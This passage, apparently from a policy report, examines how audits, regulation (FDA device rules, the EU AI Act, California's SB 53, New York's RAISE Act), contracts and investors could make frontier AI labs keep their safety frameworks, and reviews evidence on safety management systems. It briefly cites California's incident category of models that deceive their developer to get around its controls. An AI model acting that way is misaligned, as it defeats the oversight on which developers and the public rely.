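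| Anthropic's procedural review | A skipped, late or unauthorised step under the company's own policy | A decision that followed every step but rested on bad evidence |
| METR's review of a Risk Report | Faulty reasoning, miscounted evidence, a threshold that the company has probably crossed | Facts missing from the material that METR received |
| An audit at AAL-2 | A conflict between what the company states and what its systems show, anywhere in the organisation | A careful, coordinated deception |

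For months, Anthropic's contractors chatted with models whose bioweapon filters were off. This case is a fair test of what audits would catch. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor whose scope was limited to products might never have heard of the contractor platforms, since they were not a product. A procedural reviewer would probably have passed the February Risk Report, and a reviewer who read only that report would not have learned about platforms it left out.

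An auditor with access to the company's systems could have asked for a list of every place where people could reach a model without its filters, and then compared the list with the access logs. The comparison matters more than the list because staff who had come to regard the contractor platforms as normal might have left them off in good faith, but the contractors' conversations would still have been in the logs.

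## Attaching legal and commercial consequences

An auditor who finds contractors using an unfiltered model can prove that a lab broke its own rule, but the consequences for the lab depend on who else can act on the finding. A certifier can withdraw a certificate and METR can publish a critical review, but neither can fine a lab or take a model off the market. The agency that regulates American device makers has far stronger powers.

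### How American law makes a device maker's procedures binding

A medical device is legally "adulterated" if the methods or controls used to manufacture it do not conform to the FDA's rules, even if it works perfectly. Selling an adulterated device is illegal. The Justice Department has used this wording in a consent decree.

The FDA first issued manufacturing rules for devices in 1978. Since 2 February 2026 they have consisted mainly of ISO 13485, a standard written by a private committee, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The agency kept control of the text by adopting the 2016 edition specifically, so a later edition will bind American companies only if the FDA amends its rule. American statutes also prevail wherever they conflict with the standard.

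Certificates have no legal force in this arrangement. According to the FDA's question-and-answer page *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), the agency neither requires nor issues ISO 13485 certificates, and a company that holds one must still admit inspectors. The FDA schedules inspections by risk.

A Texas case shows how little the government has to prove. Novamed and Oral Surgery Marketing made implants from Proplast, a porous material that tissue and bone can grow into. Inspectors issued four critical reports between March 1989 and February 1991, and many of their observations were repeats. The companies had not calibrated an oven and a strength tester as their own procedures required, and had not properly investigated some complaints. The government seized the products. At the trial, doctors testified that the implants failed less often than similar ones, and nobody contradicted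 them.

In *United States v. Undetermined Quantities of Var. Articles* (1992), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas still ordered the companies to forfeit everything. The government did not have to show that any device was deficient. Substantial compliance was no defence if the FDA considered full compliance necessary. The judge refused to overlook the violations as trivial, partly because the companies had received several warnings. Besides the doctors' testimony, the evidence about safety included reports to the companies that their implants might have caused or contributed to serious injuries.

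Under a similar law for AI, a lab that skipped a required test could not defend itself by showing that the model would have passed.

A case seldom begins with a seizure. The usual course is slower:

1. Inspectors write down significant violations on a form called a 483.
2. The company has 15 business days to send the agency its corrections, or a plan for them.
3. The agency classifies the inspection as requiring no action, voluntary action or official action.
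4. In a serious case it may send a warning letter, which FDA calls its principal means of achieving prompt voluntary compliance.
5. If the company still doesn't correct the violations, the government can seize products, seek civil penalties or ask a court for an injunction.

FDA can skip steps or take several at once, but its inspection manual tells staff to seek voluntary correction first and to weigh the risk to patients. It reserves official action mainly for serious, systemic or repeated failures that could significantly endanger people. One of its examples is a company that underestimates a risk and therefore decides against a formal investigation, much as Philips Respironics did in 2018. So the government can win in court without proving that a device is dangerous, but evidence of danger largely determines which cases reach court.

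The final step can be very expensive. FDLI's *Deconstructing the Consent Decree* (2020) explains that a seizure affects only the batches the government identifies, whereas an injunction can stop a company from shipping anything made under unlawful conditions. In a case over an infusion pump, the government named Medtronic's chief executive and a senior vice president as defendants alongside the company, according to the Justice Department's *Medtronic Corporation and Executives Agree to Consent Decree*. The Justice Department's *District Court Enters Permanent Injunction Against New Hampshire Company* describes a settlement in another case that required a factory to close, with limited exceptions, until the company had taken corrective action.

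Even a warning letter can cost a company sales. The standard text, which MedTech Intelligence reproduces, warns that federal agencies may take the letter into account when they award contracts.

All of this requires competent factory inspectors. In RAPS's *QMSR is live*, an expert named Trautman worries that the FDA may have lost specialised inspectors over the previous year. An AI regulator would start with a worse shortage of inspectors.

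### Article 17 and the first European standard

Article 17 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. They must run a documented quality management system that includes a strategy for complying with the Act, a statement of what managers and other staff are responsible for, and procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after release, reporting serious incidents and keeping records.

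A provider could work out for itself what this means in practice, or it could follow EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, wrote this standard at the European Commission's request and adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

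Companies that follow a standard cited in the Official Journal get a "presumption of conformity". Suppose two companies sell hiring software. The first follows EN 18286, so authorities presume that its quality management system meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers, unless they have evidence otherwise. The second designs its own system, which is also legal, but it has to show that the system satisfies each requirement. Neither gets a presumption that its software is accurate or secure, because those are separate requirements with their own standards, which were still in development in October.

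In *EN 18286*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), who work for the certification company BSI, compare the standard with its two nearest relatives.

| | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an auditor assesses | Whether the organisation consistently meets customer and legal requirements | Whether the organisation governs AI responsibly | Whether the system keeps each AI product in line with the AI Act throughout its life |
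| Design and testing | General rules for any product | Controls on the process, which the organisation selects | Requirements for each AI system |
| Reports to authorities about serious incidents under the AI Act | Not covered | Not covered | Required |
| Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | No | No | Yes |

Naderi and colleagues describe EN 18286 as having two layers. The organisational layer resembles ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to that standard already has much of it. The layer for individual products is closer to ISO 13485, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification helps least with this layer.

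Unlike ISO, EN 18286 defines quality only by regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company therefore could not count a weaker safeguard as a quality improvement just because customers liked it. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), also has an annex on consulting people whose rights a system might affect.

Providers don't have to meet Article 17 yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep updated, gives missing standards as one reason for the delay. The standards organisations had missed deadlines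 in April and August 2025.

### What Article 17 leaves out

Article 17 does not cover general-purpose models as such. If a company builds hiring software on a frontier lab's model, that company is normally the provider that needs a quality management system. The lab would need one if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, but not merely for training a more capable model or letting its staff use that model before release, although these activities may carry the worst risks.

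A lab could still adopt EN 18286 voluntarily. Naderi and colleagues estimate, from a late draft, that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of its clauses at a company outside the high-risk category. Another 37% would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16%, including the compliance strategy and monitoring after release, would lose most of their meaning because they refer to duties the company doesn't have. The certificate would show "quality" without showing compliance with any specific requirements. A lab could avoid this by naming other requirements for the auditor to use, such as those in its safety framework. BSI sells such audits, so it has an interest in finding uses for them.

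The EU may eventually commission standards for general-purpose models, though by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Whoever writes such a standard helps decide what the law requires in practice, so it would matter a great deal how openly standards organisations work. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained that the Commission was doing too little to keep the drafting of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards organisations for more transparent procedures and suggested ways to do so. Unlike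 labs, most civil society groups can't afford to send experts to years of committee meetings, so published drafts and voting records would help outsiders see who had weakened a clause.

### The laws that reach frontier labs

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which requires providers of the most capable ones to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice describes how a company can meet these duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show another adequate way of meeting them, and can expect more requests for information.

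Only harmonised standards can provide a presumption of conformity, so signing the code does not bring one. A signatory commits to carrying out its own safety framework, so skipping a test that the framework requires would break the code. That would be good evidence of a violation, but the Commission would still have to show that the company had breached the Act itself.

The code also turns part of the CAPA procedure into a reporting duty. After a serious incident, a company has two to 15 days, depending on the harm, to send a first report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The reports must include a root cause analysis and the corrective measures the company took or recommends.

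Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Through the AI Office it can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, more directly binds a lab to its own safety framework. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the strictest duties and must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

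The California law lets large developers decide most of what their frameworks contain, but they must describe how they use national and international standards and what internal governance practices ensure that they follow their frameworks. A developer that commits to yearly internal audits in its framework, for instance, is legally required to carry them out. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

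New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main governance duties | A framework, assigned responsibilities, adequate resources and outside evaluations | A published framework, and quarterly summaries to the state of risks from internal use | A published framework in more detail |
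| Breaking one's own framework | Breaks the code; evidence of a breach of the Act | A violation | Similar to California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection under an EU directive since August 2026; the code forbids retaliation | Special protection for risk staff; general protection for others | New York's general labour law |

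The two American laws apply to specified kinds of incident, which can be narrow. California's list covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. A missed test is not covered unless it leads to one of these incidents.

California already protected employees who report a suspected violation of the law, and SB 53 makes breaking a framework illegal. An engineer in California who reasonably believes that the lab skipped a required test is therefore legally protected from retaliation for reporting it to the attorney general or a manager. Staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks have additional rights, including an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on the investigation. But these protections cover only reports to authorities and certain people inside the company,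 so employees who speak to an outside evaluator such as METR depend mostly on the lab's own rules.

None of these laws has been in force long enough to show how regulators will use it. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, and California's attorney general for eleven months. By comparison, the FDA has enforced manufacturing rules for medical devices since the 1970s.

### Customers, insurers and investors

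A customer can make a lab's safety commitment binding by contract, without waiting for a legislature. For example, a bank that buys access to a model could require the lab to follow the lab's own safety framework and to disclose any breach. If the contract names the version of the framework in force at signing, the lab can't weaken its duty to the bank by publishing a new one.

The remedy is usually weak, however. A court normally awards a customer compensation for its own losses, and contracts often cap the amount. A skipped bioweapons test causes the bank no loss unless something goes wrong, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. The right to cancel the contract or withhold payment is more useful, provided the bank has another supplier and is willing to switch.

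Governments have more bargaining power and a stronger legal tool. If a company knowingly makes a false claim for payment under an American federal contract, the False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who brings the case can receive up to 30% of the recovery. But the Supreme Court held in 2016 that a broken requirement can support such a case only if it was material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knows that a company missed required tests and keeps paying, it will struggle to argue later that the tests were material.

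An insurer can charge a lab more if its controls are poor, require an audit before offering cover, or refuse to pay if the lab lied about its tests. This works well for risks with many past claims, such as fires. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and the losses could exceed both the policy limit and the value of the lab. The lab would then have little reason to buy enough cover.

Consumer law has already made companies' voluntary privacy promises binding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. In 2012 it put Facebook under an order after accusing the company of breaking such promises. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over accusations that it had violated that order. This route is slow because a first case often ends with an order and no fine. The FTC would also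 have to show that an AI lab's false statement was likely to affect consumers' choices. That is easier to show for a privacy promise than for a claim about testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist.

Investors may be the most powerful private enforcers, especially once a lab sells shares to the public. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document in which a company registers shares for sale in the United States. If an S-1 contains a material false statement or a misleading omission when it takes effect, people who buy the shares can sue without proving that the company intended to deceive them. The usual legal protection for forecasts does not apply to an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had good reason to be careful with the amended filing's statement about its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

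Vague statements are much safer for a company than specific ones. American courts often dismiss lawsuits over general promises to act responsibly, because a reasonable investor would not rely on them. A sentence such as "we test every model before release" is riskier because a plaintiff could prove it false. A lab can also mislead investors by warning that it might miss a safety test when it already has.

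Boeing's case shows that a safety statement can be expensive for a company even when the main harm is to people who own no shares. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle accusations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the first crash. Its former chief executive agreed to pay $1 million. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then the two crashes had killed 346 people, and Boeing's share price had fallen. Investors would have little to claim after a safety failure that left the share price unchanged.

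### One skipped evaluation

Suppose a publicly traded lab has $20 billion in annual revenue. The framework it published under SB 53 requires a bioweapons evaluation of the exact version of each model it releases. In March 2027, the evaluation would delay a launch by three weeks, which the lab expects to cost it $5 million in profit per day, or $105 million in total. It releases the model anyway and states on its website that it completed every required test. Staff run the evaluation three weeks later, the model passes, and nobody has been harmed.

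| Route | Who could learn of it | Who could act | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, from the lab's report on the model, a request for documents or a whistleblower | The Commission | At most $600 million (3% of revenue); restrictions on the model |
| SB 53 | A whistleblower, or a reader who notices that the published results are incomplete | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million for the missed test and perhaps another $1 million for the false statement |
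| RAISE Act | Much the same people | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million if this is a first violation |
| Customer contract | A customer with a right to audit or to receive notice | That customer | A cancelled contract, but little compensation |
| Federal contract | An employee, who could share in the recovery | The Justice Department or the employee | Three times the government's loss plus penalties, if the test was material to payment |
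| Insurance | The insurer, at renewal or after a claim | The insurer | A higher premium or a refused claim |
| Consumer protection | The FTC or a state, probably from press reports | The same agencies | An order, with heavy fines if the lab breaks it |
| Securities law | Investors and the SEC, once the news is out | Both | Depends mainly on how far the share price falls |

The California penalty would not deter this lab on financial grounds alone. Even if the lab were certain to pay $2 million, it would still be $103 million ahead. A lab of this size earns $1 million in revenue about every 26 minutes.

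The European maximum fine of $600 million is large enough to deter the lab from skipping the test. Skipping it would gain the lab $105 million, so it would stop paying off once the chance of the maximum fine exceeded 17.5%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first violation that harmed nobody. A fine of $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, would be less than the gain even if the lab were certain to pay it.

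These sums leave out bad publicity, lost staff and a regulator's scrutiny of the lab's next release, all of which could matter more than a fine. They also treat the decision as a deliberate calculation, when it was more likely a rushed choice by people who expected the model to pass. Even so, removing the gain would be easier than raising the fine. If a regulator could keep the model off the market until the lab completed the test, skipping the test would save no time. The FDA can get this result through a court, and the Commission's power to restrict a model comes close.

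Under most of the routes, the breach would be hard to discover. Nobody was hurt, so the lab would not have to report a safety incident under SB 53 or a serious incident under the EU code. The AI Office might notice a gap in the lab's report on the model, but a lab willing to mislead readers of its website might mislead the office too. Otherwise, the evidence would have to come from an employee who speaks up or an outsider with access to the test logs. An FDA inspector can ask for a pump maker's test records on an ordinary visit, but California's attorney general does not routinely inspect labs in this way. A law that clearly prohibits the lab's conduct may therefore go unused for lack of evidence.

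### Whether labs will promise less

If a lab can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to remove the promise. A framework that commits the lab to "500 hours of testing on the exact version" creates a legal risk that "appropriate testing" does not. On this argument, making commitments legally binding would lead labs to drop the precise ones that make enforcement possible.

In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company explained that the voluntary policy could go beyond what the law required. This is a reasonable way to keep ambitious goals, but it also means that a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the framework that California can enforce. The law's ban on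 misleading statements still applies to what the company tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Fear of a $1 million fine under SB 53 probably doesn't explain a decision as large as Anthropic's to drop its pause commitment, even though the decision came less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The commitment was in the company's voluntary policy, and the company gave other reasons for dropping it. The device industry provides little evidence on whether enforcement makes companies promise less, because the early reactions to the FDA's new access concern the candour of audits.

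The objection is strongest against SB 53, which makes a lab keep its promises but sets few minimum standards for what it must promise. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, which may embarrass it but doesn't prevent the change. The objection is weaker in Europe, where a lab must evaluate its most capable models whatever its framework says. Device makers have even less freedom to weaken their commitments, since ISO 13485 prescribes which procedures they must have. A pump maker, for example, must investigate complaints even if its quality manual doesn't mention them.

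A legal minimum would therefore protect the promises that matter most. At first, it could consist of procedural rules requiring frontier labs to test the exact version of a model before release, keep the logs, name the person who approved the release, and give an inspector access. Legislators could write these rules without settling how dangerous a model has to be before a lab must stop, and labs could not escape them by wording their commitments more vaguely. Rules about the required level of safety are harder to write, and labs may well promise less about that level if the law penalises only companies that made specific commitments.

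## Studies of whether management systems improve safety

A legal duty to test models, keep logs and name the person who approved a release is worth imposing only if such controls make organisations safer. Researchers have looked for this effect in factories, chemical plants and hospitals. Their results conflict, partly because organisations that adopted a management system often already differed from those that didn't.

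### Why certified factories can look safer than they are

Imagine 100 factories of equal size. Fifty are careful and have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, and fifty are careless and have 6. A new safety certificate becomes available, but getting it doesn't change how anyone works. Careful managers are more likely to want one, so 40 of the careful factories get certified but only 10 of the careless ones do.

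| | Careful factories | Careless factories | Average injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the certificate | 40 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Without it | 10 | 40 | 5.2 |

The certified factories have 46% fewer injuries, and a certifier could truthfully advertise that figure. But the certificate did nothing to reduce injuries. The difference is a selection effect, because the factories that applied were already safer.

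Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose mostly careless factories join a safety programme because regulators are targeting them, and the programme cuts every member's injuries by a fifth. If 40 careless and 10 careful factories join, members average about 4.2 injuries per 100 workers and non-members 2.8, so the programme appears to increase injuries even though it reduces them.

Randomly assigning factories to certification would solve the problem, as random assignment did for environmental audits in the Gujarat trial. But companies rarely let researchers decide whether they get a certificate, so most studies rely on two weaker methods.

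The first method is matching, in which researchers pair each certified factory with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past injuries. In the example, they would compare careful factories with other careful ones, find 2 injuries in each group and correctly conclude that the certificate had no effect. Propensity score matching pairs factories by a single number, the estimated probability that a factory with given features would seek certification.

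The second, called difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. If injuries fall from 5 to 4 at the certified factories and from 5 to 4.5 at similar uncertified ones, half of the drop at the certified factories would probably have happened anyway, and the other half is the estimated effect of certification.

Neither method can account for unrecorded changes that coincide with certification. A new plant manager who cares about safety might apply for certification and replace the most dangerous machines in the same year. A factory might also apply after an unusually bad year, when injuries were likely to fall anyway. Record-keeping can instead make certification look less effective than it is, because a certified factory may have fewer injuries but record a larger share of them.

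### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety since replaced by ISO 45001, has some of the best results. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. Using matching and difference-in-differences, it estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by a further 20%, and reduced cases serious enough for the worker to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%.

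A plant with 50 cases a year would have about 10 fewer. BSI, which sells such certificates, reports that the study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces and writes that the research could "conclusively prove" the standard's benefits. That claim is too strong, because a safety-minded new manager could still explain part of the drop. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, notes that an association of certifiers supplied the certification data. This is less worrying because the injury figures came from the government, without the certifiers' involvement.

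Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found better safety after certification in a sample of 211 publicly listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that a fault in one part quickly affects others. That description fits an AI lab well. But sales growth, productivity and profits rose too, which makes it harder to tell whether the standard helped or companies sought certification while they were improving in general.

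The effect on safety seems to be smaller for ISO 9001, the general quality standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies that didn't. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

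Matching can't rule out that managers adopt ISO 9001 when they already expect to grow. The small drop in injuries, if real, is a welcome side effect, since the standard wasn't designed to prevent injuries. A lab that wants fewer dangerous releases shouldn't expect much from a system designed around customer satisfaction.

### Certificates without the work behind them

Averages over all certified companies can hide differences in how well they implement a standard. Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied how thoroughly certified facilities had implemented ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Overall, certified facilities did not perform significantly better on environmental measures than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented the standard well did perform better than uncertified facilities, but the rest did not. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), low implementation meant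 that a company had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating its system.

Researchers call it decoupling when a company holds the certificate while its daily practice goes on unchanged. This can happen without a fraud like PIP's. The pump company could write a good calibration procedure, follow it carefully in the month before each audit and neglect it for the rest of the year. Customers would still reward the company for the certificate, and the scale would be out of calibration much of the time.

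Decoupling may also explain why some studies find no effect. Suppose 40 of 100 certified plants use the system seriously and cut their pollution by 20%, while the other 60 change nothing. The average cut is 8%, which can easily be too small to distinguish from normal variation in production. A researcher would then report that certification had no significant effect, although it had worked at 40 plants. Customers and regulators couldn't tell from the certificates which plants those were.

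However, the plants chose how seriously to take the standard, and those that took it seriously may have had better managers who would have cut pollution without it. The result is therefore good evidence that a certificate alone is a poor signal, but weaker evidence that thorough implementation causes the improvement.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has had a programme similar to the labs' voluntary frameworks since 1989. Its main trade association started Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt more than 100 management practices. The programme was a response to an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people, and to the industry's declining reputation in the United States, where favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

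The codes prescribed activities but not results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and could meet the requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the 1990s the assessments did not need an outside check, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

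In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the programme. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is uncertain, because the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared companies only with themselves over time. That test, however, depends heavily on the few companies that joined or left after the programme began. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions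 more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members' reductions sped up after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members most, by drawing outside attention to them. Members could hide behind a "smoke screen" because joining made careful and careless companies look alike.

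Three later studies complicate this account. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) returned to emissions with a method designed to remove the selection effect. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) looked at accidents. The programme made certification by an outside body mandatory in 2005, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested whether that helped.

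| Study | Outcome | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Toxic emissions | 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | Members improved no faster, perhaps more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Pollution | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Members did worse than comparable plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Accidents | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Members had 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year by one method and 0.66 fewer by another |
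| Li and colleagues | Accidents, before and after mandatory certification | 1,136 facilities, 1996–2010 | No significant effect of certification |

The two accident estimates differ because they come from different ways of correcting for selection. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran got the larger one from differences in how much pressure regulators put on companies over pollution. This pressure made companies more likely to join, and they assume it had no direct effect on accidents, so any difference in accidents that went with it should be due to the programme. On that assumption, membership cut accidents by 69%. But a company under pressure over pollution might also replace old pipes and tanks, which would prevent accidents whether or not it joined. Propensity score matching gave the smaller estimate, a cut of about 15% if the starting rate was the same. Even the smaller cut would save about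 $180 million a year.

A plausible reason the same programme would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. None of the studies tested this explanation, but it matters for AI because the worst harms from a model would also fall mostly on people outside the lab.

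### Hospitals

American hospitals offer far more data than chemical plants, and patient deaths are a clear outcome to measure. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, a hospital needs either accreditation from a private organisation or an inspection by its state. About three quarters pay for accreditation, mostly from the Joint Commission.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had state inspections, using 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over. It adjusted for the patients' other illnesses and for each hospital's size, location and type.

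| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and in patients' ratings were statistically significant, and patients slightly preferred the state-inspected hospitals. KFF Health News' *Benefit Of Multimillion-Dollar Industry That Accredits Hospitals Called Into Question In Study* reports that Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, said big, wealthy hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and that people expected them to have better outcomes. That selection effect should have favoured the accredited hospitals, so the small differences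 are more disappointing.

Every hospital in the study had some form of inspection, so the comparison can't show what would happen without any. State inspection and private accreditation may also have become similar. The difference in medical deaths, 4 patients in every 1,000, would be important if real, but it missed the strict significance threshold that Lam and colleagues had set because they were testing several outcomes.

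In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, Pellegrini (2019) objected that accreditation can't improve every aspect of quality and that researchers should measure the outcomes it is designed to improve. This is reasonable if supporters name those outcomes before seeing the results, since otherwise no study could count against accreditation.

Other hospital studies have had mixed results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review from 2021, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and 5 reported none. Some of the favourable results came from comparing hospitals that complied closely with the accreditor's standards with hospitals that complied poorly. Like the ISO 14001 study, these results suggest that following the standards matters more than having a certificate, but hospitals that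 were already good may find it easier to comply.

*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after South Korean hospitals gained accreditation. A simple before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the effect of accreditation from that of better treatment everywhere. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, a 2024 evaluation that did use a comparison group, found no significant improvement overall, and deaths in hospital rose. Accredited hospitals may have begun to receive sicker patients, but that explanation is less convincing because deaths from heart attacks also rose.

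The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, published in 2026, compared two American accreditors on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference in one, deaths from heart failure. Even if the accreditors were equally good, 24 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 71% chance of finding at least one such difference.

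*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Joint Commission inspections at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It compared patients admitted during an inspection with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after it. Patients admitted during the inspection were less likely to die within 30 days, and mortality returned to its earlier level once the inspectors left.

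Selection can't easily explain this, because a hospital doesn't become richer or better managed for one week. The most likely explanation is that staff were more vigilant with inspectors in the building, though the researchers couldn't see what staff did differently. If so, the hospitals could provide safer care than they normally did, and accreditation hadn't made that level of care routine. For labs, this favours evaluators who are present all year over auditors who visit once.

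### What the better results have in common

Depth of implementation is the factor most consistently linked to better performance. It distinguished good performers from the rest among ISO 14001 facilities and in several of the hospital studies. Outsiders have difficulty seeing it, so an auditor needs access logs as well as procedures. Depth also doesn't always last. Boeing had adopted a well-regarded model of safety culture, but employees still found its procedures confusing.

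Sanctions are the second possible explanation. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plant operators that, according to the researcher Joseph Rees, greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of a federal regulator. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not account for all of the reduction in risk.

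King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and that they need clear, impartial evaluation, often by a third party. A certifier that reports a failure helps only if someone then makes the company fix it, and the Responsible Care results suggest that evaluation alone doesn't achieve much. Li and colleagues found that adding mandatory outside certification to the programme had no significant effect on accidents, though they may have missed a small effect because serious accidents are uncommon even among 1,136 facilities.

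The type of hazard also seems to matter. The standard for workplace injuries reduced injuries considerably, while the general quality standard barely did. Someone who has to prevent hands getting caught in a press knows what to look for and can tell within months whether a new guard works. A duty to "continually reduce waste" gives much less direction.

Part of the same advantage is that everyone can count injuries, so an employer that has more than its neighbours knows it has a problem. Responsible Care specified activities but not results, so members could complete the activities and pollute as before. But a measure helps only if companies can't easily improve it without improving safety.

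Workplace injuries are specific and countable, they cost the employer money, and a regulator can punish the employer for them. These four features tend to occur together, and no study has varied them separately, so the injury studies can't show which of them made the difference.

### How far the results apply to AI labs

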